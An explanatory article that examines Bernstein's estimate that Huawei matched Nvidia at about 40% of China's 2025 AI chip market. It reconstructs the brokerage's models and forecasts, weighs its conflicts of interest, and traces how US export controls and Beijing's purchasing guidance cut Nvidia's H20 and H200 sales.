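# Bernstein's estimate that Huawei matched Nvidia in China's AI chip market in 2025

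## What did Bernstein estimate?

Bernstein, a global equity research and brokerage firm, estimated in January 2026 that Huawei and Nvidia had each taken about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, with the market totaling roughly $20.4 billion. Huawei is a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that also designs AI chips. Nvidia, a California company, is the world's leading supplier of AI chips. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had held about two thirds of the Chinese market in 2024. It expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to grow to about 50%.

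At about 40% each of a $20.4 billion market, Huawei and Nvidia would each have sold about $8.2 billion of AI chips in China in 2025. That figure is calculated from rounded numbers, and no press account attributes it to Bernstein. If "about 40%" means anything from 38% to 42%, each company's sales were between $7.8 billion and $8.6 billion, and either could have been ahead by several hundred million dollars. The remaining fifth of the market, about $4.1 billion by the same calculation, went to AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and to smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Hygon.

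### The chips and the two companies

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers, and running the model means using it to answer requests once it is trained. Both mostly involve multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of those multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Buyers usually get the chips on cards or inside servers. Anyone measuring the market has to decide whether to count chips, cards or servers, because a server costs much more than the chips in it.

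Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company held about 95% of the Chinese market before US export controls, which ban the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a licence for it. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for Chinese customers, the H20, to comply with those rules, but the US government blocked its sale for part of 2025.

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The United States began cutting the company off from the most powerful foreign chips and chipmaking machinery in 2019, and Huawei has since relied on its own designs and Chinese manufacturing. Its buyers are often internet companies that used to equip their data centres with Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the firms that have ordered chips for 2026.

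### Why a brokerage counts chips

Outsiders have to estimate these sales. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public dataset of AI chip sales, notes that companies do not disclose exact numbers for most chips and periods, though Nvidia discloses more than the others.

Bernstein's estimate is sell-side research, the company and industry analysis that a brokerage writes for investors. The brokerage sells trading services, and the funds that buy them (the "buy side") use the research to decide which shares to own. To forecast Nvidia's revenue for next year, an analyst has to estimate how much the company will sell in China. Analysts use market share to forecast profit, and the profit forecast to set a price target, the level they think the shares should reach.

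An earlier Bernstein report, *China AI* (Lin, Rasgon and Zhu, 2025), set out to measure the supply of and demand for AI chips in China after Washington let H20 sales resume. The report also circulates under a Chinese title, as Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* (2025) ("big report on China's AI chips"). The analysts rated Nvidia "Outperform", meaning that they expected its shares to beat the market, and set a target price of $185. They gave the same rating to Hygon and to SMIC, the Chinese foundry (a company that manufactures chips others have designed). Cambricon and AMD got the lower rating of "Market-Perform".

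Bernstein recommends both Nvidia and SMIC in the same document, so it has no obvious reason to tilt the count towards either country. Its analysts do have opinions about the policies that affect the figures, however. Stacy Rasgon, who covers American chip companies for Bernstein, told Fortune (2025) that banning the H20 meant "effectively handing the AI market and training over to companies like Huawei". This doesn't discredit the estimate, but the figures are working assumptions for investors, and analysts revise them as the facts change. Most of the public sees them second hand because the full reports go to paying clients.

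### A share of what?

"Market share" can mean two quite different things here. Revenue share is a company's part of the money spent in a market. Unit share is its part of the number of chips or cards shipped, whatever their price or power. Average selling price, which is revenue divided by units sold, connects the two:

revenue share = unit share × (the company's average selling price ÷ the market's average selling price)

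Suppose one company sells 100,000 cards at $12,000 each and its only rival sells 200,000 at $6,000 each. Each takes in $1.2 billion, half the market's revenue, but the first company's unit share is only a third. The formula also gives the first company half the revenue, because the market's average price is $8,000 and one third times 12,000/8,000 is one half.

Gaps of that size occur in practice, even within one company's product range. Lin and colleagues expected the B30, a chip Nvidia was then planning for China, to cost about half as much as the H20. Each B30 sold would have counted as one unit, just like an H20, but brought in about half the revenue.

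The distinction matters because the best-known rival figures are based on units. The market research firm IDC put 2025 shipments in China at about 4 million cards, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. In IDC's figures, Nvidia still led and all the Chinese makers together had nearly 41% of the market, about the share Bernstein gives Huawei alone.

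Bernstein probably measured revenue, though press accounts of the 40% figures don't make this clear. The best evidence is the firm's earlier work, in which Lin and colleagues measured the whole market in dollars and calculated Chinese suppliers' share of that total. The $20.4 billion total fits the same approach.

Huawei's reported sales are roughly consistent with the 40% figure being a share of revenue. Tom's Hardware puts the company's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion, which is about 37% of the $20.4 billion market. An exact 40% would be $8.2 billion. However, the $7.5 billion may include sales outside China, and it would change if complete systems were valued differently.

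Sergey Diakov, summarising Bernstein's modelling for a news site, describes Huawei's predicted half of the 2026 market as revenue of roughly $12 billion, which implies a total market of about $24 billion. But he also describes the market growing from $37 billion in 2025 to $69 billion in 2027, and half of any figure in that range is at least $18.5 billion. These figures cannot all measure the same market in the same way, so his summary is poor evidence for any of them.

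Bernstein's definition of an AI chip is less clear. In July 2025 its analysts added up Nvidia's H20 and B30, AMD's sales and the output of Chinese vendors, but no press account gives a comparable list for January 2026. Huawei sells Ascend chips in clusters of thousands, and including the price of the surrounding equipment would overstate its share relative to a supplier whose products Bernstein valued by the card. Huawei also runs a cloud business, and the chips it installs in its own data centres may not appear as sales. A tally of official sales would also miss smuggled Nvidia hardware, which several recent criminal cases suggest is reaching China.

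The $20.4 billion total raises a similar doubt because it is little more than half the $37 billion of supply that Bernstein had projected for 2025 the previous July. Sales may have fallen far short of the projection, or the two totals may cover different things.

### How the figures became public

Bernstein's forecast for 2026 came out before its estimate for 2025. On 5 December 2025, the Chinese business site TMTPost reported a new Bernstein prediction that Nvidia would fall to 8% of the market in 2026 and Huawei would reach roughly 50%. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) shows that the figure then circulating for Nvidia's 2025 share was still 54%. The estimate that Nvidia had 40% in 2025 came out in January.

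Bernstein published *China Semiconductors*, a review of the sector, on 7 January 2026. It is a plausible source for the new 2025 figures, but nothing public confirms this. On 16 January, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES published Levi Li's article *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, which opens with Bernstein's estimate that Huawei's share had risen. The rest of the article is available only to subscribers.

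The Associated Press reporter Chan Ho-Him cited Bernstein's figures on 29 June 2026 in a story that ABC News carried as *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Chan wrote that Nvidia had about 40% of the market in 2025, "roughly matched by Huawei", and repeated the forecasts of 8% and 50%. The story also quotes Antonia Hmaidi, a semiconductor specialist at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who agreed that Nvidia had lost significant ground and that Huawei now led in China. Her view supports the direction of Bernstein's figures but is not evidence of their size.

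Chan gave no market total and did not specify whether the shares were of revenue or units. The $20.4 billion is the least documented of the headline figures. It does not appear in the Associated Press story or in the reports in TMTPost, Nikkei Asia and Tom's Hardware. It is safer to treat it as attributed to Bernstein than as confirmed, and the same caution applies to the $8.2 billion derived from it.

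Several outlets reported the 8% forecast, but they were all repeating a single forecast from Bernstein. Nikkei Asia took it from Chinese media that cited Bernstein, in an article KrASIA republished as *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*, and Tom's Hardware then took it from Nikkei.

### The 2024 starting point

Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's 2024 share, 66%, is the most consistent figure in the series across reports. It appears in Nikkei Asia's article, in TMTPost's and in a 2025 CNBC report relayed by Neowin's *Nvidia may lose more market share in China if export restrictions persist*. If Bernstein measured both years in the same way, Nvidia's share fell by about 26 percentage points from 2024 to 2025.

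None of these accounts includes Huawei's starting share, but it must have been below 34%, because Nvidia had 66% and Huawei shared the rest with AMD, Cambricon and other suppliers. Huawei therefore gained at least six points in 2025, and probably many more.

Estimates of Huawei's chip sales do not narrow this down much. In a report for the US government, Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024, according to The Wire China. Nvidia also had a stake in the estimate. Gregory Allen, an export control specialist who favours the restrictions, told The Wire China that the company was trying to scare policymakers with the size of the Huawei threat.

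| Bernstein's figures | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66% | about 40% | about 8% |
| Huawei | below 34% (derived) | about 40% | about 50% |
| All other suppliers | below 34% (derived) | about 20% (derived) | about 42% (derived) |

The last row shows that Bernstein expected Nvidia to lose about 32 points between 2025 and 2026 and Huawei to gain only about ten, although the forecast is usually described as Huawei taking Nvidia's place. The other 22 points would go to AMD and the smaller Chinese companies. TMTPost gives AMD's predicted share as about 12%, and KrASIA gives the Chinese companies' combined share as around 80%. With Nvidia's 8%, these add up to 100%, so the published figures are consistent. They leave about 30% of the market for Chinese suppliers other than Huawei, which is more than all companies besides Nvidia and Huawei held in 2025.

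China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% in the first half of 2026. That is more than four times the share Bernstein had predicted for the full year.

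## How did Bernstein reach its figures, and how did they change?

Only Bernstein's clients can see the calculations behind the 40% estimate, but the firm's July 2025 report shows how its analysts measure this market. Lin and colleagues estimated what Chinese buyers would spend on AI chips if they could get all they wanted, then added up what each supplier could deliver. Where supply fell short of demand, they used supply as the level of sales. They expected a shortage throughout 2025, which they attributed mainly to limits on foundry capacity and CoWoS, a packaging technique that joins a processor to its memory.

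Some of Bernstein's evidence came from "channel checks", conversations with a company's customers, distributors and suppliers about orders and shipments. From these, Bernstein concluded that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had accounted for more than 80% of Chinese demand for the H20 in 2024, and that potential orders for the B30 were close to a million units. Channel checks are a sensible way to study a market in which companies disclose little, but they are better for learning what customers want than what they will be allowed to buy. With so few big customers, a single instruction from Beijing could make the forecast wrong.

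### The July 2025 model

Before the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Bernstein had projected Chinese demand of $39.5 billion for the year, with Chinese vendors supplying 37% of it. That works out at about $14.6 billion for Chinese companies and $24.9 billion for foreign ones. Bernstein then estimated that the ban would cost Nvidia $16.8 billion in H20 sales.

When Washington let sales resume, Nvidia still had to restart production, which left it about four months of 2025 in which to make and sell the chips. Lin and colleagues assumed that it would recapture $10.5 billion of the lost sales. They added $2.8 billion for the B30, with shipments starting in September, and about $1 billion for AMD:

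$39.5 billion − $16.8 billion + $10.5 billion + $2.8 billion + $1.0 billion = $37.0 billion

Bernstein estimated that China's total supply of AI chips in 2025 would fall $2.5 billion short of demand. Before the H20's return, it had projected a $12.6 billion gap.

The $37 billion sum leaves out $1.5 billion in extra sales that the ban had brought Chinese vendors and that the analysts expected them to keep. Adding it gives $38.5 billion. The report's summary does not show how the analysts counted these sales.

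The boldest assumption was the $10.5 billion, which comes to about $2.6 billion a month over four months. The $16.8 billion loss, spread over the nearly nine months from 9 April to the end of the year, is about $1.9 billion a month. By this arithmetic, which is not Bernstein's, the analysts expected Nvidia to sell H20s about a third faster after the ban than it would have without one. Months of unfilled orders might have justified that. The summary also mentions a possible further $3 billion if Nvidia restarted production sooner, but gives no figure for a weaker recovery than expected.

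### Where the 54% came from

The July model yields almost exactly the 54% that TMTPost reported as Nvidia's 2025 share, if the extra $1.5 billion of Chinese sales replaced Nvidia sales instead of adding to the total. Chinese suppliers would then have $14.6 billion plus $1.5 billion, or $16.1 billion, and AMD would have $1.0 billion. The rest of the $37 billion, $19.9 billion, would be Nvidia's:

$19.9 billion ÷ $37.0 billion = 53.8%

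This is a reconstruction, and the match could be a coincidence, but Diakov's summary of a later Bernstein model also puts Chinese production in 2025 at $16 billion. The 54% was therefore probably a July forecast, made with more than five months of the year left and dependent on H20 sales that had not yet happened.

### The cut to 40%

The later estimate implies Nvidia sales of about $8.2 billion. If it covers the same products as the July model, Bernstein cut its estimate of Nvidia's Chinese sales by nearly $12 billion, or almost 60%.

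Bernstein cut its Nvidia figure earlier than most English-language coverage suggests. The lower figure was already public six weeks before Li's January article in DIGITIMES. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language technology news, lists an EE Times China article of 5 December 2025 on Bernstein's prediction that Nvidia's share would fall from 39% to 8%.

TMTPost published its 54% figure on the same day. Both outlets gave 2026 forecasts of 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei, so they were probably describing the same Bernstein report. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that TMTPost paired the new 2026 forecast with the old 2025 estimate. Even the 39% figure was partly a projection, because almost four weeks of 2025 remained on 5 December.

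Bernstein's later estimate for Nvidia, about $8.2 billion, looks much like its July estimate with the expected recovery taken out, though Bernstein may have rebuilt its model in other ways. In July the analysts had counted on $13.3 billion from the return of the H20 and the launch of the B30. Without that money, Nvidia's $19.9 billion falls to $6.6 billion, or to $8.1 billion, very close to the later estimate, if the extra Chinese sales did not come out of Nvidia's total. Beijing had urged Chinese technology companies to avoid the H20, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*, which would explain why an analyst would remove the recovery.

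### Did Bernstein cut its estimate for Chinese suppliers too?

*Why China Won't Get Its Nvidia*, from the newsletter Tech Buzz China (2026), gives more of Bernstein's market share estimates for 2025: 40% for Huawei, about 4% for Cambricon and about 2% for AMD. With Nvidia at 40%, Chinese suppliers together had 58%. The table applies those shares to the $20.4 billion total. Every dollar figure in the table is derived, except the totals and AMD's $1.0 billion.

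| Sales in China, 2025 | July 2025 model | Later estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $19.9 billion | $8.2 billion | −$11.7 billion |
| AMD | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Chinese suppliers | $16.1 billion | $11.8 billion | −$4.3 billion |
| Total | $37.0 billion | $20.4 billion | −$16.6 billion |

On these numbers, Bernstein cut its estimate for Chinese suppliers by about a quarter, but another account of its work suggests otherwise. A Sino Defence Forum member, gotodistance, posted a summary of the later model in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. It gives the Chinese companies' share as 58%, as in the table, but values it at $16 billion. Those two figures imply a total market of $27.6 billion, not $20.4 billion.

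The $16 billion may be what Chinese companies could produce, and the $11.8 billion what they sold. A chip made in autumn and delivered in spring counts towards production in one year and sales in the next. The summary may also have put a revised share beside an old dollar figure, or the $20.4 billion may be too low.

Huawei's reported revenue fits the smaller estimate of the market better. Tom's Hardware gives that revenue as $7.5 billion, which would be 27% of a $27.6 billion market, far below Bernstein's 40% share. Tech Buzz China quotes an IDC figure of $25.9 billion for China's "AI computing power market" in 2025. That is closer to the larger estimate, though IDC may be counting equipment that Bernstein leaves out.

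Either way, the estimated parity came mainly from Bernstein lowering its estimate of Nvidia's sales. If the market was $27.6 billion, Nvidia's 40% share would be $11 billion, far below the $19.9 billion in the July model. Lowering only Nvidia's July figure, to $8.2 billion, would have cut its share to about 32%. Lowering only the other suppliers' figures would have raised it to about 62%, so any cut to the Chinese suppliers kept Nvidia's share higher than it would otherwise have been.

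The July summary has no separate figure for Huawei, so Bernstein may have raised its estimate for Huawei while lowering those for smaller Chinese companies. The figures do not support the idea that it found a large amount of extra Chinese sales between July and December.

The Tech Buzz China article also puts the penetration of Chinese AI chips among internet companies at under 15%, even including Huawei, which seems to conflict with a Chinese share of 58%. Both figures can be true if the 15% refers to all the hardware those companies have installed, much of it bought in earlier years, while Bernstein counts one year's sales. Public buyers may also explain part of the gap. Local governments and state-owned telecoms operators led more than half of China's AI computing projects as of August 2024, according to the same article, and they have less reason than internet companies to stay with Nvidia's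 software.

### The 2026 forecast, supplier by supplier

Bernstein's 2026 forecast is easier to reconstruct. Tech Buzz China gives the shares Bernstein predicted for the main suppliers, and Diakov's revenue figure for Huawei implies a total market of about $24 billion. The sales figures below are derived by multiplying the shares by that total for 2026 and by $20.4 billion for 2025.

| Supplier | 2025 share | 2025 sales | 2026 share | 2026 sales |
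|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 40% | $8.2 billion | 50% | $12.0 billion |
| Nvidia | 40% | $8.2 billion | 8% | $1.9 billion |
| AMD | 2% | $0.4 billion | 12% | $2.9 billion |
| Cambricon | 4% | $0.8 billion | 9% | $2.2 billion |
| All others | 14% | $2.9 billion | 21% | $5.0 billion |

If the "others" are all Chinese companies, such as Hygon, Chinese suppliers would sell about $19.2 billion in 2026. That agrees with the $19 billion of Chinese supply reported by gotodistance and the share of around 80% reported by KrASIA. The 2026 figures are therefore much more consistent with each other than the 2025 ones.

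They also help to explain the contradictory totals in Diakov's summary. The forum post describes the $37 billion for 2025 as demand, so the larger numbers are probably what Chinese buyers would like to spend, and the $24 billion is what suppliers could sell them. Jensen Huang's estimate of about $60 billion for the Chinese market by 2026 also makes more sense as a measure of demand. But this doesn't explain the summary's figures for 2023. It gives Chinese vendors $9 billion of sales and a 19% share, which would mean a market of $47 billion that year, larger than in 2025.

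Under the forecast, Nvidia's sales would fall by more than $6 billion while the market grew by about 18%, so its competitors would have to increase their combined sales by about 80% in one year. For the Chinese companies, that growth depends on manufacturing. Zuhair reports in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* that Bernstein expected Huawei's shortages of production capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip) to ease.

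AMD's 12% is the strangest figure, because its sales in China would have to grow about sevenfold. There was some reason for optimism. ETO lists a November 2025 report that AMD had US approval to export its MI308 chip to China, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Wired that the company was prepared to pay the US government about 15% on those sales. Tech Buzz China also says that existing data centres prefer whatever is cheapest to switch to, and thinks this helps to explain AMD's foothold.

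That argument is weak because most of those data centres were built around Nvidia's chips and software, and moving to AMD has costs too. Chinese pressure on companies to stop buying American chips would presumably also affect AMD. Bernstein's full report may answer these objections, but public accounts of it do not explain why AMD should gain from policies that drive Nvidia out.

### Did Bernstein revise the forecast after the H200 decision?

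On 8 December 2025, three days after the 8% forecast became public, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Tech Buzz China says Bernstein's forecast for Huawei depended on export restrictions tightening further, but Trump's announcement loosened the American restrictions.

There is no public sign that Bernstein changed its forecast in response. The Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished in January mentioned Trump's decision and still gave 8%. Tech Buzz China gave the same figure on 30 January, as did the Associated Press in June. TrendForce also repeated it in 2026, but put Huawei's share "above" 50% instead of about 50%.

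Nikkei and TrendForce both took the forecast from other news outlets, so they may have been repeating the December version. Their reports are only weak evidence that Bernstein reviewed its forecast and kept it. A later Bernstein report in *China Semis* (Lin, Ma and Cui, 2026) covers Huawei's plans for improving its chips but does not update the market shares.

H200 sales could change the market shares substantially. Bernstein expected China to remain short of AI chips in 2026 and 2027, according to gotodistance. In a shortage, extra Nvidia chips would mostly add to total sales instead of replacing Chinese ones. From the derived figures for 2026, $5 billion of H200 sales would raise Nvidia's share from 8% to about 24% and reduce Huawei's to about 41%. With $10 billion, the two companies would be level again at about 35% each.

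Sales of $10 billion would have been plausible by Bernstein's own estimates. In July, it thought Nvidia could sell $10.5 billion of the weaker H20 in four months. The 8% is therefore mostly a prediction about what the two governments would permit, rather than about Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips.

### What the stock ratings imply

Bernstein's ratings for Chinese chip companies became more favourable as its estimates of their market share rose. Between July 2025 and May 2026, the firm upgraded Cambricon from Market-Perform to Outperform and raised its target price from 600 yuan to 2,000. Lin and colleagues gave Outperform ratings to all seven Chinese companies they covered in the May report, including Hygon and SMIC. An Outperform rating means Bernstein expects the stock to beat the regional market index by more than 15 percentage points within 12 months.

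These recommendations all assume that Chinese buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers, which the May report calls "our localization thesis." Chinese suppliers' rising share of the AI chip market supports that thesis, but the effect of Huawei's share is more mixed. Huawei has no publicly traded stock, so investors who want to profit from its growth have to buy its suppliers, and SMIC is the obvious one. Huawei competes with Cambricon and Hygon, and the analysts warn that its progress leaves those two with less to gain than the foundries and toolmakers. An inflated figure for Huawei would therefore strengthen the case for SMIC but weaken the case for Cambricon.

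The disclosures at the back of the May report describe the more direct conflicts of interest. Bernstein may trade for its own account in the shares it writes about. Its affiliates had done investment banking work in the previous year for 16.5% of the companies it rated Outperform and 17.8% of those with the middle rating, so banking clients do not appear to get better ratings.

Bernstein says it does not pay analysts for particular recommendations or for bringing in banking business. Their pay depends partly on "productivity and proactivity of investment ideas", which may favour striking forecasts. The forecast that Nvidia's share would fall from 40% to 8% in a year is striking, but nothing suggests that this incentive affected it.

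Bernstein's stock ratings give more reason for caution about its 2026 forecast than about its 2025 estimate. The forecast that Chinese companies will supply around 80% of the market is closely tied to what Bernstein was recommending to investors. The 2025 estimate showed Huawei level with Nvidia because Bernstein had sharply cut its expected sales for Nvidia, a stock it had also been telling clients to buy.

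## Why did Nvidia's sales in China fall?

Most of the revenue Bernstein cut from its Nvidia estimate was for chips the US government had already agreed to let Nvidia sell. Washington caused the first collapse in sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20. From July onwards, Beijing was the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales. China's big technology companies mostly still wanted Nvidia's chips.

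| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia's sales in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US cuts off high-end AI chips | Nvidia sells weaker versions |
| October 2023 | US widens the rules | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| July–August 2025 | US agrees to license the H20 for 15% of the revenue | Little or no recovery |
| After July 2025 | Beijing tells companies not to buy the H20 | Nvidia stops making it |
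| November 2025 | Beijing tells state-funded data centres to use domestic chips | Nvidia loses access to public projects |
| December 2025 | US agrees to allow the H200 for 25% of the revenue | No immediate sales |
| January 2026 | US starts reviewing H200 applications case by case | Still no sales by mid-May |
| July 2026 | Beijing reportedly offers limited H200 permissions | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October |
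| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 | No further shipments planned |

### The US controls

Nvidia kept selling chips in China after the first US controls, but it had to change which ones it sold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department cut off Chinese access to high-end chips such as Nvidia's A100. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the aim was to keep the most advanced processing power from China's military and surveillance agencies. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections to other chips. A year later the department widened the rules to cover chips like these, and Nvidia designed the H20.

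The American government accepted this at the time. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" of the permitted kind to China. The H20 earned Nvidia between $12 billion and $15 billion in 2024, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia still had two thirds of the market that year. Huang says it held 95% before the controls, so they may already have reduced its share, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

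Demand for the H20 jumped in early 2025 after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released AI models that nearly matched the best American ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run them. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia didn't have one, so it had to stop selling H20s there.

Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion write-off for stock and commitments it could no longer use. The write-off does not measure lost revenue, which Bernstein estimated at $16.8 billion for the rest of the year.

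By then Nvidia had been able to sell the H20 for about 14 weeks of 2025. If customers were buying at the rate Bernstein had expected for the rest of the year, those weeks would have brought in about $6.2 billion. This calculated figure is three quarters of the $8.2 billion that Bernstein's later estimate implies for Nvidia's whole year, so Nvidia probably made most of the sales behind its 40% market share in the first few months.

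This also helps explain a remark by Huang that seems to contradict Bernstein's estimate. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had dropped to zero, as Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025) notes. Nvidia could have had no share in October and still have had 40% for the year. Huang was also lobbying against the controls, which gave him a reason to describe the loss as starkly as he could.

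### Beijing turns down the H20

In July 2025, after Huang held meetings at the White House and in Beijing, the Commerce Department reversed itself and said it would license the H20. AMD won the same concession for its MI308. In August the US government added the condition that it receive 15% of the revenue from these sales, which Becher calls unprecedented. Bernstein was then expecting $10.5 billion in H20 sales, of which the government would have collected about $1.6 billion. Nvidia would have kept the rest, so the payment alone gave it little reason not to sell the H20 in China.

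The Chinese authorities then told AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Brookings says Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal. That may be a slight overstatement, but Bernstein's later estimate is inconsistent with sales anywhere near $10.5 billion.

Bernstein's July model can be used to roughly divide Nvidia's H20 losses between Beijing and Washington. The analysts thought Nvidia could recover $10.5 billion of the $16.8 billion once licences returned. The other $6.3 billion was lost regardless of what Beijing did, because of the ban itself and the time needed to restart production. If Nvidia didn't recover the $10.5 billion because Beijing told companies not to buy, then Beijing accounts for just over 60% of the loss and Washington for just under 40%.

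This calculation probably understates Washington's role in the decline. The $10.5 billion figure was optimistic, and Beijing might not have turned against the H20 if the US government hadn't just shown that it could cut off the supply. Brookings similarly argues that Chinese officials expected Washington to block the H200 too, once Chinese companies had learned to build competitive models with it.

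Brookings also thinks Beijing was protecting an infant industry, and compares the chips to payment cards. In the early 2000s China kept out Visa and Mastercard while its own network, UnionPay, was still inferior, and it did not give Mastercard an operating licence until 2020. Merchants put up with worse service in the meantime. The comparison is a plausible account of how Chinese officials think, but it is an outsider's interpretation, and the authorities told companies the reason was security.

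In November 2025 Beijing issued guidance that state-funded data centres should use domestic chips. It had earlier discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 with their own money. Restrictions on projects the state helps fund are easier to enforce and harder for a foreign supplier to get around. The guidance also affects large customers, since public bodies lead many of China's AI computing projects.

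The pressure extended beyond public projects to private companies. Counterpoint Research wrote in December that the authorities had reportedly barred ByteDance from using additional Nvidia chips in new data centres. It added that state procurement lists now explicitly favoured chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers.

The November guidance came too late to explain much of the fall in Nvidia's China sales in 2025, but it matters more for later years. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by TrendForce, China plans to spend about two trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of the core technology. Chips are only part of that spending, and Nvidia can compete for at most a small share of it, however good its products are.

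### The H200 stalls

When Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, analysts expected strong demand. TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) predicted that imported chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325, would take nearly 30% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Counterpoint Research thought the H200 might win back a 10% to 25% share for Nvidia. Both said the outcome would depend on what Beijing allowed.

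The US government takes its 25% as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States, where the tariff applies, on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. They probably take this route because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In January 2026 the United States eased its licensing policy so that officials would consider each H200 application individually, subject to security conditions. In March Huang said that Nvidia had received licences and was restarting production. By May, Reuters was reporting that the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But according to Brookings, Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies as of mid-May.

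The shipments got stuck at customs because the Chinese and US governments had set contradictory conditions. According to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China.

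Trump said that China hadn't bought any H200s "because they chose not to". That accurately described the Chinese government's position, but Chinese companies had placed orders.

Beijing eased its stance somewhat over the summer. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running trained models). Several big internet companies then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report.

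Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October include these deliveries, with $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, well below the reported ceiling of 200,000.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's reported sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

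On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, interim chief executive during Huang's brief absence, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", which could refer to either government, according to a Bloomberg report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that Beijing was the main obstacle, but Washington may have contributed, because the Commerce Department had announced tighter export rules the day before Kress spoke.

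Nvidia is still trying to sell AI chips in China. Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* reports that the company planned to begin small shipments of another chip tailored to Chinese customers by the end of 2026, and that several customers had already ordered it.

### What the buyers wanted

Chinese companies could buy only the chips that both the US and Chinese governments allowed, so it is hard to tell which ones they would have chosen freely. Chip prices and the companies' orders suggest that they still wanted Nvidia's chips.

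By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China. Both prices come from one person who spoke to Reuters, and they reflect scarcity as well as demand. Still, sellers would have struggled to triple their prices if buyers had thought Huawei servers would work just as well.

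ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed orders for more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, a total of over $35 billion, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters exclusive carried by BNN Bloomberg. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card, designed for powerful desktop computers, and it complies with the US export rules. The three companies' orders are worth more than the entire Chinese market implied by Bernstein's 2026 forecast, about $24 billion.

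The $35 billion overstates real demand, though, because customers who expect rationing have an incentive to ask for more than they need. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which would be $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion for the three companies. Nvidia also planned to start commercial deliveries only in early 2027, so the orders would add almost nothing to its 2026 sales.

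*Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies wanted the cards mainly for inference. Beijing most wanted them to use Chinese chips for this work, but they were willing to run it on an Nvidia card not meant for large data centres.

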